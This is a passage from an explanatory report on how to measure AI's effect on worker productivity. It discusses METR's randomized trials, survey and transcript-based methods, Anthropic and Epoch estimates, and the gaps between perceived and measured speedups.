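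After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which the companies completed tasks and major features tracked in their planning software showed no statistically significant change. Larger or more complex tasks could have hidden a real gain, but Chen and Stratton found no change in task size or complexity.

Some of the extra code got held up in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per request and asked for corrections almost twice as often. Companies responded by raising the share of employees who review code by 14%.

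Companies may have completed more work even though the change wasn't significant. Neither UA.News nor TechRadar gives a confidence interval, so a modest increase might still fit the data. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, suggests that it may be too early to see an effect, or that cautious companies use AI mainly on low-priority work. It also suggests that engineers spend the time they save on testing and tidying old code, which might help later without adding features now.

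CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, has similar evidence from 28 million runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch (the shared version of the code) fell by 7%. A few very active teams may account for the 59% rise, so the contrast might be smaller within a typical team.

### When a count becomes a target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

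The raw increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026. Output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI, then rises further as use accumulates. The further gains are less certain, because productive developers also accumulate more use. Two alternative methods gave average effects since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

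Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach such a target, as the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features rose to 2.1 times their earlier level and those for bug fixes to 2.6 times, but the company's data couldn't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence that developers didn't game the target, but caution that it doesn't show what the extra code was worth.

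The gain also depended on the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits better with what METR found on mature projects.

The target figure didn't capture changes in code review. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. In Chen and Stratton's companies, pressure on reviewers mostly caused delays, but here it also reduced human scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure wouldn't detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain.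 AI laboratories' figures for merged code also leave out human review and code quality.

### Which quantity answers which question

| Question | Quantity | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long will this list of work take? | Time on fixed tasks | Hours with and without AI, on tasks defined in advance | Leaves out the benefit of choosing different tasks |
| Is the team delivering more? | Output | Completed features or releases, with a check on their size | People can raise a count without doing more useful work |
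| Is the work still good enough? | Quality | Defects, corrections and blind ratings of the finished work | Some faults take months to appear |
| Is AI worth its cost? | Value | Revenue or another agreed measure of worth, with people free to choose tasks | Often depends on a judgement about the counterfactual |

Quality should be measured alongside each of the other three, since people can save time or raise output by doing worse work. Time on fixed tasks is the easiest measure to define, but it has become harder to record. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, because they may work on three tasks in the same hour.

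If people can't agree on how to measure value, an employer could use the estimated uplift on old tasks as a lower bound and the estimated uplift on new tasks as an upper bound, provided that staff know fairly well where AI helps them. Bounds of +33% and +50% may be enough to decide on a subscription, but if they are +67% and +200%, the employer still has to find out what the new work is worth.

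## Running a fair comparison once people depend on AI

A randomized trial comparing work with and without AI needs participants who are willing to do some work without it. METR found enough of them in early 2025, but in a second trial later that year, some developers refused to take part and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

Investigators can respond by randomizing people instead of tasks. In its two trials, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so developers worked both ways. Investigators can instead randomly assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole study. They can also give everyone the same task, which usually requires randomizing people because nobody can start a task afresh after solving it.

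| Design | What it controls | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize each person's tasks | Differences between people | Participants can hold back tasks for which they want AI |
| Randomize people, who bring their own tasks | Choices about which tasks to submit for a coin flip | It needs far more people, and some will refuse or quit if they might lose AI |
| Randomize people and set them all the same task | Task choice and difficulty | The result may not hold for other tasks |

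### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 and kept the basic design of METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of open-source projects, some small or recently started. METR also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

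| Group | Time change | Confidence interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Tasks took less time with AI in both groups, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined change in task time of about −6%, with an interval of roughly −16% to +5%.

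The new recruits' smaller saving is surprising, because some of them worked on the kind of young project where AI should help more. But a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in three.

The change from +19% in the first trial to −18% among the returning developers is less likely to be due to chance. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in forty. Better models may have contributed, but the developers had also had more time to practise, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source programmers during 2025. The groups also differ, since the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who returned.

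### Why METR called the data unreliable

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concluded that METR's later trial gave an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant from the first trial felt torn about returning because they wanted to help but liked using AI. The later trial therefore tends to miss the developers who expect the most from AI.

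Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the draw disallowed AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. This can distort the result even if the draw was fair. Suppose each condition gets 40 one-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks, and AI cuts every duration by a quarter. If developers finish everything, tasks average 1.6 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. If they abandon five of the four-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to 1.33 hours, and AI seems to save only 10% instead of 25%. A regression like the one in the first trial, which compares tasks with the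 same forecast, would correct for this if the abandoned tasks had looked long from the start, but not if they had turned out harder than expected.

Time records also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for 40 minutes, then spends ten minutes checking the agent's code. She could report the 20 minutes she spent on the task or the full hour. If the task takes 40 minutes by hand, AI appears either to have halved the time or to have increased it by 50%. METR thought this problem was less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but the problem has probably grown since. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of researchers at OpenAI were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно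 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Someone who works this way would struggle to keep the two conditions separate, because her agents could be finishing AI-allowed tasks while she does an AI-disallowed one by hand.

METR thinks the trial probably understates how much time AI saves, because the missing developers and tasks are those with the highest expected savings. This argument assumes that developers expect larger savings on tasks where AI really helps more, even if their forecasts are wrong on average, as they were in the first trial. That trial gives some support for this assumption, since it found no slowdown on tasks where developers had forecast large savings.

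The trial could also overstate AI's help if developers chose tasks that suited AI, and some said agents had led them to do this. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Part of the time saving came from doing less if they lowered their standards when using AI, while the trial missed part of the benefit if they wrote more tests with it.

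METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on participants' impressions, gathered in conversation, and this kind of impression proved wrong in the first trial.

Bowley attributes the trial's breakdown to developers being so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. That goes too far, since METR did collect data from 57 developers and thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals. Refusals are also poor evidence about speed, because people can be reluctant to give up a tool that doesn't save them time. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

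### What withheld tasks do to the result

Suppose a team plans 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. With AI, the 40 tasks take 20 hours and the rest still take 60, so the total falls from 100 hours to 80, a true time change of −20%.

If the developers withhold half of the 40 tasks, the trial covers 80 tasks. These would take 80 hours without AI and 70 with it, so the measured change is −12.5%. Randomization has worked, and this figure is correct for the 80 submitted tasks, but it is wrong as an estimate for all 100, where the change is −20%. Running the trial with ten times as many tasks would narrow the confidence interval around −12.5% without bringing the estimate closer to −20%.

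| Share of the 40 tasks withheld | Time change in the trial |
|---|---|
| None | −20% |
| A quarter | −16.7% |
| Half | −12.5% |
| Three-quarters | −7.1% |
| All | 0% |

METR's surveys don't show which row is closest to its own trial, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks. If 40% of developers withheld half of the tasks that AI speeds up, and the others withheld none, a fifth of those tasks would be missing. The trial would then show −17.4%, which is not far from the true effect. This fits METR's view that the bias is limited because selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks.

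But a few very long tasks can matter more than many short ones. If the developer also had one job that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI, like the ones METR's participant avoided, AI would cut the total for all 101 tasks from 120 hours to 82, a change of −32%. If the developer withheld only that job, the trial would show −20%. Withholding it would change a log-scale estimate much less.

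The effect is similar when people refuse to join the trial. If half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save 10%, the average saving for equal amounts of work is 25%. If half of those who would save 40% refuse to join, the average saving in the trial is 20%.

METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. Money alone may not be enough for the heaviest users. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are hypothetical and don't measure time saved, but they suggest that such people would want a great deal in return for months without AI. They might accept less for a few days without it.

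### Randomizing people

In a trial that randomizes people, each participant uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Because tasks aren't randomized individually, participants have less reason to hold back the ones they'd rather do with AI. Those given AI can also organise their whole week around it, by running several agents or taking on work they'd never have attempted by hand. Investigators can compare what the two groups produce in a month without timing individual tasks. This makes the design better suited to measuring value uplift than randomizing tasks.

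Randomizing developers instead of tasks makes recruitment harder. METR expects more selection among developers under this design, because anyone who joins might have to do all their work without AI instead of half. People may also quit once they learn which group they are in, which is worse than refusing to join. If people who hate working without AI quit only the no-AI group, the two groups are no longer alike, whereas if they had all refused to join, the groups would still be alike but wouldn't represent all developers. Investigators can reduce the bias from quitting by collecting results from people who stop following the rules and counting them in their original group.

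Randomizing people is also less precise. When every developer works in both conditions, a fast developer lowers the average time in both, and the comparison can cancel this out. When each developer works in only one condition, a few extra fast developers in the AI group look like an effect of AI. Suppose N developers do m tasks each, half of the tasks or half of the people get AI, and AI has the same effect on everyone. On a log scale, the standard errors are roughly:

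randomizing tasks: 2σₜ ÷ √(N × m)

randomizing people: 2√(σₚ² + σₜ² ÷ m) ÷ √N

σₚ is the standard deviation of average speed between people. σₜ is the standard deviation in duration between one person's tasks, after allowing for any forecasts.

With 60 developers, 15 tasks each and both standard deviations at 0.5, the standard error is 0.033 if tasks are randomized and 0.133 if people are. If the estimate were zero, the confidence interval would run from −6% to +7% with randomized tasks and from −23% to +30% with randomized people. Randomizing people would require 960 developers to match the precision of randomizing tasks with 60. Investigators can narrow this gap by using records of how fast people worked before the trial to adjust for differences between them.

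This approach is easier with beginners, who have no AI-assisted routine to give up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with language models or with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the other group. The trial found no benefit on this measure, but with so few successes in either group, it couldn't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

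### Setting everyone the same task

If the investigator assigns everyone the same task, participants can't withhold it, and nobody gets a harder one by chance. METR lists this among the designs it might use instead of letting developers bring their own work. But the result then depends heavily on which task the investigator chooses. Writing a small new program would probably show a larger gain from AI than fixing a bug in an old library that only its maintainer understands.

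Using many tasks makes the result less dependent on any one of them. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who work on such trials. The solutions they document include standard task libraries and evaluation infrastructure with recorded versions. Recording versions matters because a company may update its model between trials or during one. However, models may learn published solutions to a shared library's tasks during training and then do better on those tasks than on ordinary work.

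Researchers also have to choose whom to study. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) aimed for a representative sample of the UK workforce in its pilot study of common workplace tasks, reported in *AI and the future of work*. Results from that kind of sample would apply to far more people than METR's do. But if a study requires some participants to work without AI, its sample stays representative only if people who depend on AI agree to take part.

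The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes avoiding this problem with a study in which nobody works without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, then pay engineers to do it with the latest tools. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. The post estimates that running 50 tasks averaging an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as AI research.

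The proposed test is easy enough to repeat for each new model, but the time the job would take without AI is a guess. If an engineer builds the interpreter in four hours with AI, the 80-hour estimate implies a 20x speedup, but the speedup is only 10x if the job would have taken 40 hours. This error wouldn't affect comparisons between models, because the same estimate applies to each and cancels out.

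### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that directly compares two Anthropic models. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model.) Each participant could spend eight hours of active human time on the task.

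Participants who used Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. That is a speed multiplier of about 1.8x (8 / 4.4), or 45% less time. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method, in a format that gets less review than its research posts. Because the pilot used only one task, it is better evidence of whether the method is practical than of how much faster Fable 5 makes research in general.

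The design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Everyone has AI, so people who depend on it have much less reason to refuse, and nobody can withhold a task. Because METR counts a person's active hours, it doesn't have to divide an agent's unattended running time between tasks. The 1.8x is therefore a saving in human effort, which may differ from the saving in calendar time or computing cost.

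This kind of multiplier also depends on how quickly progress levels off. Suppose people with an older model get a script's runtime down to 42 minutes after five hours of work, and to 40 minutes after eight. If people with a newer model reach 40 minutes after five hours, they are 1.6x as fast by METR's method, although their script runs only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. If neither group improves its script further, both finish with equally fast scripts. The multiplier correctly compares how long the two groups took, but it doesn't mean that the newer model leads to results 1.6 times as good.

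The pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. For Fable 5, that would require multiplying 1.8x by Opus 4.6's speedup over no AI on the same task. If that speedup is 2x, people work 3.6x as fast with Fable 5 as without AI. If Opus 4.6 slows people down to 0.5x, the result for Fable 5 is 0.9x, and they would still be faster without AI. The −18% from METR's second trial can't be used to fill the gap, because it comes from different people, tasks and tools.

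A researcher who wants to study the perception gap in such a pilot has to ask participants about the comparison the pilot makes. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so instead of "How much faster did AI make you?", the researcher would ask how much longer the task would have taken with the other model. Participants may find this hard to answer, since each used only one of the two models on the task.

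Employers can use this design when a new model comes out by giving it to a random half of their staff a month early while the others keep the old one. This would help them decide whether to pay for the upgrade. To learn what AI as a whole contributes, they would still need some people to work without it, perhaps for a day or two on a few set tasks.

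## Using surveys and logs in place of a trial

After refusals and withheld tasks undermined its second trial, METR listed surveys and logs of everyday AI use among the methods it would try next. Both are cheap, and neither requires anyone to work without AI, so they can include the heavy users whom a trial loses. But nobody observes the work being done without AI, so the time it would have taken is a guess, made by respondents in a survey and by a language model in the log studies described here.

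### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. One question about speed asked how long respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value. The first asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second asked how many equally skilled copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked for a fraction of value, and METR designed it so that someone who answered "two months" to the first value question should answer about a half.

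The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected a higher figure for speed than for value because of Cadillac tasks, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Other surveys also give very different impressions depending on which answer one quotes. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with the tool, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour.

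METR also asked people to estimate their value uplift at three dates. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. All three estimates come from one questionnaire, in which people recalled the 2025 figure and forecast the 2027 one. People who believe that AI is improving steadily may adjust both to fit that belief, which would create the appearance of a trend. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report, but not whether the forecasts or the reports are accurate.

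METR found its 349 respondents through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's professional networks and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though people connected to METR responded much more often. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, but it suspects that those who finished had thought a lot about AI or had unusual views on it. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Heavier users and people at startups reported larger gains, so a sample with fewer of them would probably have lower medians. The results therefore may not hold for technical workers in general.

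### Why consistent answers can be wrong

METR used the overlap between its questions to look for careless answers. It gave respondents points for inconsistencies, such as three points if their speed and value answers clearly disagreed about whether AI helped, and one point if their answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three. METR removed the 10 of 359 respondents who had more than five points. Most of its main results hardly depend on that cut-off, but the median for speed can change with it.

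The remaining answers were only moderately consistent. Answers about months and about the fraction of value differed noticeably, even though METR had designed the two questions to produce matching answers. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people working in parallel have to coordinate, but the answers didn't clearly show this.

Even perfect agreement between the answers wouldn't have shown that they were right. Suppose AI raises the value of an engineer's work by 20%, but she believes AI has doubled it. She will answer "two months", "two copies" and "half", and pass every check. Such checks catch only conflicting answers, and respondents who notice that the questions overlap can make their answers agree.

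METR notes that the 1.3x people recalled for March 2025 fits what developers in its first trial forecast at the time, but those developers turned out to be slower with AI. Agreement with a mistaken forecast is no evidence that the survey figure is right, though it could still be right for the survey's respondents, who were different people and were asked about value.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the gap between perceived and measured gains and correct for it. But they might also overcorrect, do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most, and the survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

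METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a value gain of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that didn't match METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR could not confirm any of the seven claims as stated, but it picked them because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence about the many people who answered 2x.

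The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which seems consistent with a large productivity gain. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. Some respondents' answers exceeded their entire estimated pay.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

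Coding agents save a transcript of each session, including what the user typed and what the agent did. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tested whether such transcripts could replace a trial. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January, and calculated for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

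To estimate the time spent with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted as ten minutes even if the person was directing three agents in it, so she didn't have to divide their time between parallel tasks. But the method can miss time spent reading. If an engineer types messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:41, it counts 20 minutes. That is about right if she answered emails in between, but if she spent the half-hour checking the agent's code, the true time is closer to 50 minutes and the estimated speedup is 2.5 times too high.

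Deng used two language models to estimate the time the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions while keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 then judged how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng instructed GPT-5 to exclude rejected and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed.

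The factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. This is consistent with parallel agents saving time, but Deng cautions that she can't establish the cause and that the additional tasks may be less valuable.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and one staff member estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was usually within a factor of two to three of the human figure, and the correlation on a log scale was 0.83. But nobody had done these tasks without AI, so the human figures were guesses too, and both sets of estimates could be too high. Deng compares the 0.83 favourably with a correlation of 0.67 for developers in another dataset.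 That comparison is too generous to the judge, because the 0.67 measures how well developers' estimates matched recorded times rather than other estimates.

If an estimate of 4x is off by a factor of three, the true figure could be 1.3x or 12x. Averaging over many sessions reduces such errors only if they go in both directions, and in most of the 34 cases the judge's estimate was higher than the human one. Deng thinks the method can distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but it can't reliably show that someone with an estimate of 4x gains more than someone with 3x.

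For a few days, Deng also asked several staff how many times faster they had completed that day's Claude Code tasks than they would have without it. All their answers were below the judge-based factor, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but replacing a user's guess with a model's does not necessarily make the figure more cautious.

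### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower, partly because the judge tends to overestimate how long the work would take without AI. The judge often assumes that a task succeeded if the user left without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so it can miss that one session undid or retried the work of another. It also estimates the time for a generic experienced engineer, but staff usually do tasks they specialise in and would finish sooner.

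The factor also counts in full any work that people would have skipped without AI. In the sample of eight pull requests, 3.5 were such work, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose someone spends four hours with Claude Code on tasks that would have taken 16 hours by hand, a factor of 4x. If 47% of the 16 hours is work she wouldn't otherwise have done, about 8.5 hours remain. Her gain would be 2.1x if the extra work was worthless, and between 2.1x and 4x if it had some value.

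The bound is soft because a person's total gain could exceed it if they save even more time by using a chatbot for work that doesn't appear in the Claude Code transcripts. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the staff she studied.

### From AI-assisted hours to a whole day

People also do work that AI doesn't speed up, which lowers their overall gain. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at four times her normal speed and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so her overall speedup is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5x.

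This is her uplift on new tasks, because it starts from how she spends her time now. If she also spent four hours coding and four in meetings before she had AI, that old day's work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours. Her uplift on old tasks is therefore 8 ÷ 5, or only 1.6x. With s as the share of the working day that goes to AI-assisted tasks, and f as the factor on those tasks, the formulas are:

uplift on new tasks = s × f + (1 − s)

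uplift on old tasks = 1 ÷ (s ÷ f + 1 − s)

In the first formula, s is the share of the day that the work takes up now, and in the second, it is the share that the same kind of work took up before AI. The table assumes the two shares are equal.

| Share of the day | New tasks at 4x | Old tasks at 4x | New tasks at 13x | Old tasks at 13x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.75x | 1.23x | 4x | 1.30x |
| 50% | 2.5x | 1.6x | 7x | 1.86x |
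| 75% | 3.25x | 2.29x | 10x | 3.25x |

If someone used to spend a quarter of the day coding, speeding up that coding by 13x instead of 4x hardly changes how long their old workload takes. Applying a transcript study's result to a person's job therefore requires a record of the whole working day.

### Anthropic's estimate for the economy

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) applied a similar method to 100,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude website. They had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and its estimates imply that AI cut the time by about 80%.

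Tamkin and McCrory warn that Claude had no data on what users did outside the chat. An 80% time saving cuts an 84-minute task to about 17 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking the answer elsewhere, the saving falls to 44%.

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects for which developers had recorded their actual times. On a log scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude had seen only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Recorded times are a better check than other estimates, but Tamkin and McCrory had them only for software work done without AI, and not for legal work, teaching or the time that users spent with Claude.

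To estimate the gain for the whole economy from savings on single tasks, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. As METR reconstructs the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages. An 80% time saving is a 5x speedup, so productivity rises by 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. If adoption takes ten years, that is about the 1.8% a year they report.

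METR objects that an O*NET task is a group of many different tasks. One O*NET task, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and other documents. Claude may write a memo from supplied material five times as fast, but it may not speed up everything else in the group by the same amount. People may have moved towards the kinds of memo that Claude writes well, while the total time they spend on documents stays the same.

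Suppose workers spend ten hours a week on one such group of tasks, and Claude makes two hours of that work five times as fast without affecting the rest. The same work then takes 8.4 hours, a speedup of 1.19x instead of 5x. If every group were like this, the gain on old tasks across the economy would be about 2%, not 17%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the gain in value could be larger than 2%. But METR points out that if there is enough substitution within groups, even a huge speedup on the observed tasks could add very little value.

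Anthropic has since lowered its estimate because it found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder, adjusting for success rates reduced the estimated boost to annual productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The adjustment doesn't address METR's objection, because the success rates also come from conversations about tasks that people chose to bring to Claude.

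### Epoch's estimate from pull requests

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's transcripts, but some companies publish their code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the median estimate. It then added up each of the 41 core contributors' hours for each day.

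In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained work that the models estimated would take at least 24 hours by hand, which nobody could do in a day. The share was 2.0% in the same quarter of 2025, but that was only two of 101 contributor-days. It was about 1% or less in the next two quarters, which had more data, so the increase since late 2025 is too large to be chance.

The size of the share is much less certain than its direction. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the estimates, days estimated at 12 hours or more would actually total at least 24, and the share would rise from 8.2% to 25.1%. If they were half the estimates, the share would fall below 8.2%.

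This kind of error could distort the upward trend only if it changed over time. AI may write more code than a person would to do the same job. Kwa estimates from METR's first trial that developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code has become longer, the models may have counted some of the padding as extra work. The project was also new in early 2025, and a project's growth can distort before-and-after comparisons. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such tools, warns that seasonal changes can do the same.

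Epoch can't calculate a speed multiplier because its data don't include how long the contributors worked. Epoch also divides each pull request's hours evenly between the days on which its author saved changes. If someone works for three days but saves changes only on the third, all the hours are counted on that day, which could put its total above 24 even without AI. Epoch treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

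### Wording a survey

A survey should make clear which quantity it measures, such as value or time. METR recommends asking about value to learn how much more employees contribute. For time, asking how long work took with AI and how long it would have taken without it is clearer than asking for a multiplier. For example, respondents could list the tasks they finished yesterday, then report how many hours they spent on them, how many hours the same tasks would have taken without AI, and which tasks they would have done even without AI. The last question helps separate time savings from task substitution.

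Survey wording should make it as easy to report a loss as a gain. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* points out that positively framed statements can make negative outcomes look like neutral disagreement. Someone who disagrees that "AI makes me faster" may have noticed no effect or lost an hour a day.

Questions about recent work are easier to answer from memory, but Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff what percentage of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier. Staff answered in bands such as 20–40% and 40–60%, so a rise from 21% to 39% would not show up, while a rise from 39% to 41% would move the answer up a band.

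METR would shorten its own questionnaire because many participants complained of fatigue. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have a better view of what employees' work is worth, though it hasn't tested whether they are more accurate. It proposes taking away some respondents' access to AI for a month, so that the question about giving it up isn't only hypothetical.

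Researchers can also compare people's survey answers with their logs, provided that both concern the same quantity. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity, and AI users typed more characters than non-users in the study's logs, but this doesn't show that they finished sooner. Large comparisons are feasible, since Anthropic (2026) has linked survey answers to usage records for about 9,700 people. But it left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, and a productivity study that did the same would miss people who tried the tool and soon gave up.

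### Validating a model judge

The best way to test a judge is to compare its estimates with recorded times for tasks people did without AI. The tasks should resemble those in the study and include both short and long ones, because Claude's errors on short tasks went in the opposite direction from its errors on long ones. The judge should also see the same kind of material in the test as in the study. Deng's validation used transcripts, so Epoch doesn't rely on it for its own estimates from pull requests.

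Researchers should report both the correlation between estimated and recorded times and how far apart they are. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models to predict how long they would take to complete a task. GPT-5's predictions correlated at 0.55 with the actual times, but the leading models' median predictions were four to six times too long. A judge with similar errors could still rank tasks usefully, but its time savings factors would be several times too high.

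Using several judges shows how much the result depends on the choice of model, but they may all share a bias. Researchers should also check separately whether the judge can distinguish successful work from failed work, which Deng didn't test directly. She also suggests comparing the method with a randomized trial. If a trial found a 1.5x speedup where the transcripts gave 3x, researchers could correct the estimates for those workers and tools, but they would need to recheck the correction if the model or people's uses of AI changed.

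## Comparing what people believed with what was measured

Only a few studies have recorded both what people believed about AI's help and what actually happened. The errors in people's estimates don't all go in the same direction.

METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers is the best-known case of people overestimating how much AI helped them. An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, found that programmers underestimated its help (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). Two more papers make the comparison on short everyday tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, and *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with the language model GPT-4o.

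Other studies took measurements but asked about beliefs less precisely. Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) timed programmers and asked which tool they preferred; *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) summarises the experiment. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) surveyed engineers' opinions and collected records of their work as part of a randomized trial of Copilot at a large software company.

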